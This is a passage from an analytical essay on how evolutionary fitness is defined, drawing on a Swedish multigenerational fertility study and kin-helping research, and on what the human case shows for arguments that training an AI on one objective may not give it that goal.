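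Low birth rates alone do not show that people are failing at what selection favours. If every couple halved the size of its family, no allele would change in frequency. Small families might also be a good strategy if the children grew up richer and had more children in turn. The test of whether people fall short is whether those with larger families end up with more descendants than their neighbours.

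### Four generations from Uppsala

Goodman, Koupil and Lawson answered this question for one part of Sweden in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (2012). They started with 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929, and used Swedish registers to find all their descendants born by the end of 2009. They also knew what the original group's parents did for work and how many children those parents had.

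Small families did help children get ahead. People from families of one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than people from families of seven or more, and were more likely to go to university. The advantage was greatest in families that were already well off. It persisted among the cohort's grandchildren but was much weaker. The size of the original family explained 2 per cent of the variation in education in the cohort and 0.3 per cent among the grandchildren.

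The advantage did not lead to more descendants. Children from large families were somewhat more likely to die young, but later generations of these families were no less likely to survive or marry, and had no fewer children.

Goodman and colleagues then estimated each cohort member's long-term success by adding up how many more children each living descendant could expect to have, weighted by the descendant's relatedness to the cohort member. For example, two grandchildren who each expect one more child and four great-grandchildren who each expect two would give a score of 2 × ¼ × 1 + 4 × ⅛ × 2 = 1.5. The scores rose in a nearly straight line with the cohort member's number of children, across the whole range. If moderate families were best in the long run, the scores should have levelled off or fallen among people with many children. Cohort members averaged only 1.7 children, so most had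 far fewer than the people with the highest scores.

Some of this relationship is automatic, because people without children cannot have grandchildren. The important result is that the relationship stayed linear. The study can't show what would have happened if a particular couple with one child had had seven, since people who had seven may have been healthier or better at looking after children. It also covers one region of a country with a strong welfare state, and small families may have had reproductive advantages elsewhere. Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, found evidence that women in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Finland faced a trade-off between how many children they had and how well those children survived and reproduced.

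The Swedish data also show why counting copies at a fixed date can mislead. Cohort members from higher-status families had their first child at an average age of about 27, more than a year later than the others. By 2009 they had fewer great-grandchildren for a given number of children, mainly because fewer generations had passed in their families. But in a population with below-replacement fertility, shorter generations are no advantage in the long run. A lineage in which couples average 1.5 children shrinks by a quarter each generation, so it disappears sooner if its generations are short.

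Goodman and colleagues describe inclusive fitness as the production of genetic descendants, which differs from both Hamilton's measure and the folk one. Their measure includes descendants who exist because of other people's help, and it leaves out nieces and nephews, so a childless aunt scores zero however much she helps her sister.

Helping siblings is unlikely to make up for having fewer children. On both Hamilton's measure and the folk one, a person who gives up a child must help full siblings have two extra children to break even. If many people had done this, birth rates would have risen. Help might also keep nieces and nephews alive, but where nearly all children survive, it can save few more. Some childless people may still do well by these measures, but whole populations with very small families probably do not.

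Goodman and colleagues discuss an explanation of falling fertility, by the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan, that closely fits the argument about AI. Kaplan proposes that selection made people strive for wealth and status because, until recently, these led to more surviving children. In a modern economy, parents can spend almost without limit on their children's prospects, so the same motive leads them to have fewer children. This may be only part of the explanation, since Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that the recent fall in fertility has been mostly in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists several competing explanations, including the simpler one that contraception separated sex from reproduction.

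### Helping relatives

People tend to favour their relatives. In a 2007 experiment by Robin Dunbar and colleagues, volunteers held an uncomfortable position for longer when it benefited a closer relative. The researchers concluded that humans act to maximize their inclusive fitness. But many anthropologists doubt that genetic relatedness governs human kinship, because many cultures count people as close kin who are not close genetically.

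Even if relatedness predicts whom people help, it doesn't follow that they are pursuing fitness. Many mammals treat whoever they grew up with as kin. Hamilton suggested in 1964 that an animal might simply be more generous near its home. A person who feels loyal to childhood companions will mostly help relatives if families live together, but will be just as loyal to an adopted brother. As with the red doors in the maze, two different goals produce the same behaviour until circumstances change.

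The experiment also did not compare helping relatives with having children. A volunteer could put up with more discomfort for a sister than for a cousin and still not want children. That would be good evidence of a preference for close kin, but not of maximization.

### Which claims survive every definition

Writers on AI use the human case to support three different claims.

Humans do not consciously pursue fitness on any of the four measures. Personal fitness comes closest to something people want, since many want children. But a couple who want two children are content with two, even though a third would raise their score on every measure. Nobody decides how much to help a sister by counting her children at one half, or regards a child as less of an achievement because the grandparents helped. The wish for children also varies. NPR cites a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta study which found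 that American women in their late teens and twenties are much less likely to want children than earlier generations were. None of this contradicts the biologists, who claim only that organisms behave as if they were maximizing something.

Another claim is that humans fall measurably short of maximum fitness. The evidence from Sweden supports this for descendants, and the arithmetic about siblings makes it likely for Hamilton's measure and the folk one. It also holds for allele frequency if people could have had more children while others carried on as before. But the size of the shortfall depends on the definition. Suppose a woman could have raised four children but instead has two and enables her sister to have two more. She reaches half of her possible personal fitness but three quarters of her possible inclusive fitness by both Hamilton's measure and the folk one.

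Falling short of the maximum does not count against any of the biological theories either. Levin and Grafen warned that populations in a recently changed environment may be far from it. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* reports that behavioural ecologists have generally assumed that people in industrial societies do not maximize their fitness.

The claim that evolution had an exact, simple objective is the only one of the three that depends on the dispute, and none of the four measures supports it:

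- Personal fitness is simple, but it cannot account for sterile workers.
- Hamilton's inclusive fitness can account for them, but even its defenders call the claim that organisms maximize it an approximation.
- Folk inclusive fitness needs a correction to avoid counting children twice, and can still give the wrong answer for genes with large effects.
- Allele frequency gives an exact account of selection, but every allele has its own score, and the alleles in one body can favour different choices.

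No single ranking of a man's reproductive options holds for all his genes. If he has two children, neither inherits his mitochondrial genes, because only mothers pass them on. If he has none and enables his full sister to have two more, both carry copies of his mitochondrial genes. For most of his other genes, having two children himself passes on twice as many copies, on average.

The argument about AI would not change much if either Wild and West or Fromhage and Jennions were completely right, because each side's measure is maximized only under certain conditions.

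### What this means for the argument about AI

There is a good case that people who worry about AI can ignore this dispute. They need only one example of a selection process that produced a mind with goals of its own, and humans are an example under every definition. A couple who stop at one child because housing is expensive are not maximizing personal fitness, inclusive fitness of either kind, or the frequency of their alleles. Their reason for stopping is the same whether the child counts toward the parents' fitness or the grandparents'. AI developers also choose the training objective themselves and can write it down, so they don't need a biological theory to find out what it was.

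This convincingly defends the modest argument, but not Yudkowsky's stronger claim that training failed with humans even though the objective was exact and simple. If selection instead worked through many alleles that sometimes benefited from conflicting traits, and favoured different traits as conditions changed, then the mixture of human motives may partly reflect a mixed training signal. That mixture would then be weaker evidence about what happens when the signal is clear and constant.

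Sotala goes further, arguing that selection had to work through indirect motives, whereas AlphaGo could search for winning moves from the start and its training always rewarded winning. Sotala therefore expects developers who train a capable AI on one explicit goal from the beginning to get a more reliable result than evolution did.

The respondent who defended the comparison doubts that AlphaGo has a general drive to win, and thinks it more likely has many narrower drives suited to situations that come up in Go. Researchers would need better ways of looking inside such programs to find out. If the respondent is right, AlphaGo would be better evidence than humans are for what Yudkowsky wanted to show, because nobody disputes what counts as winning a game of Go.
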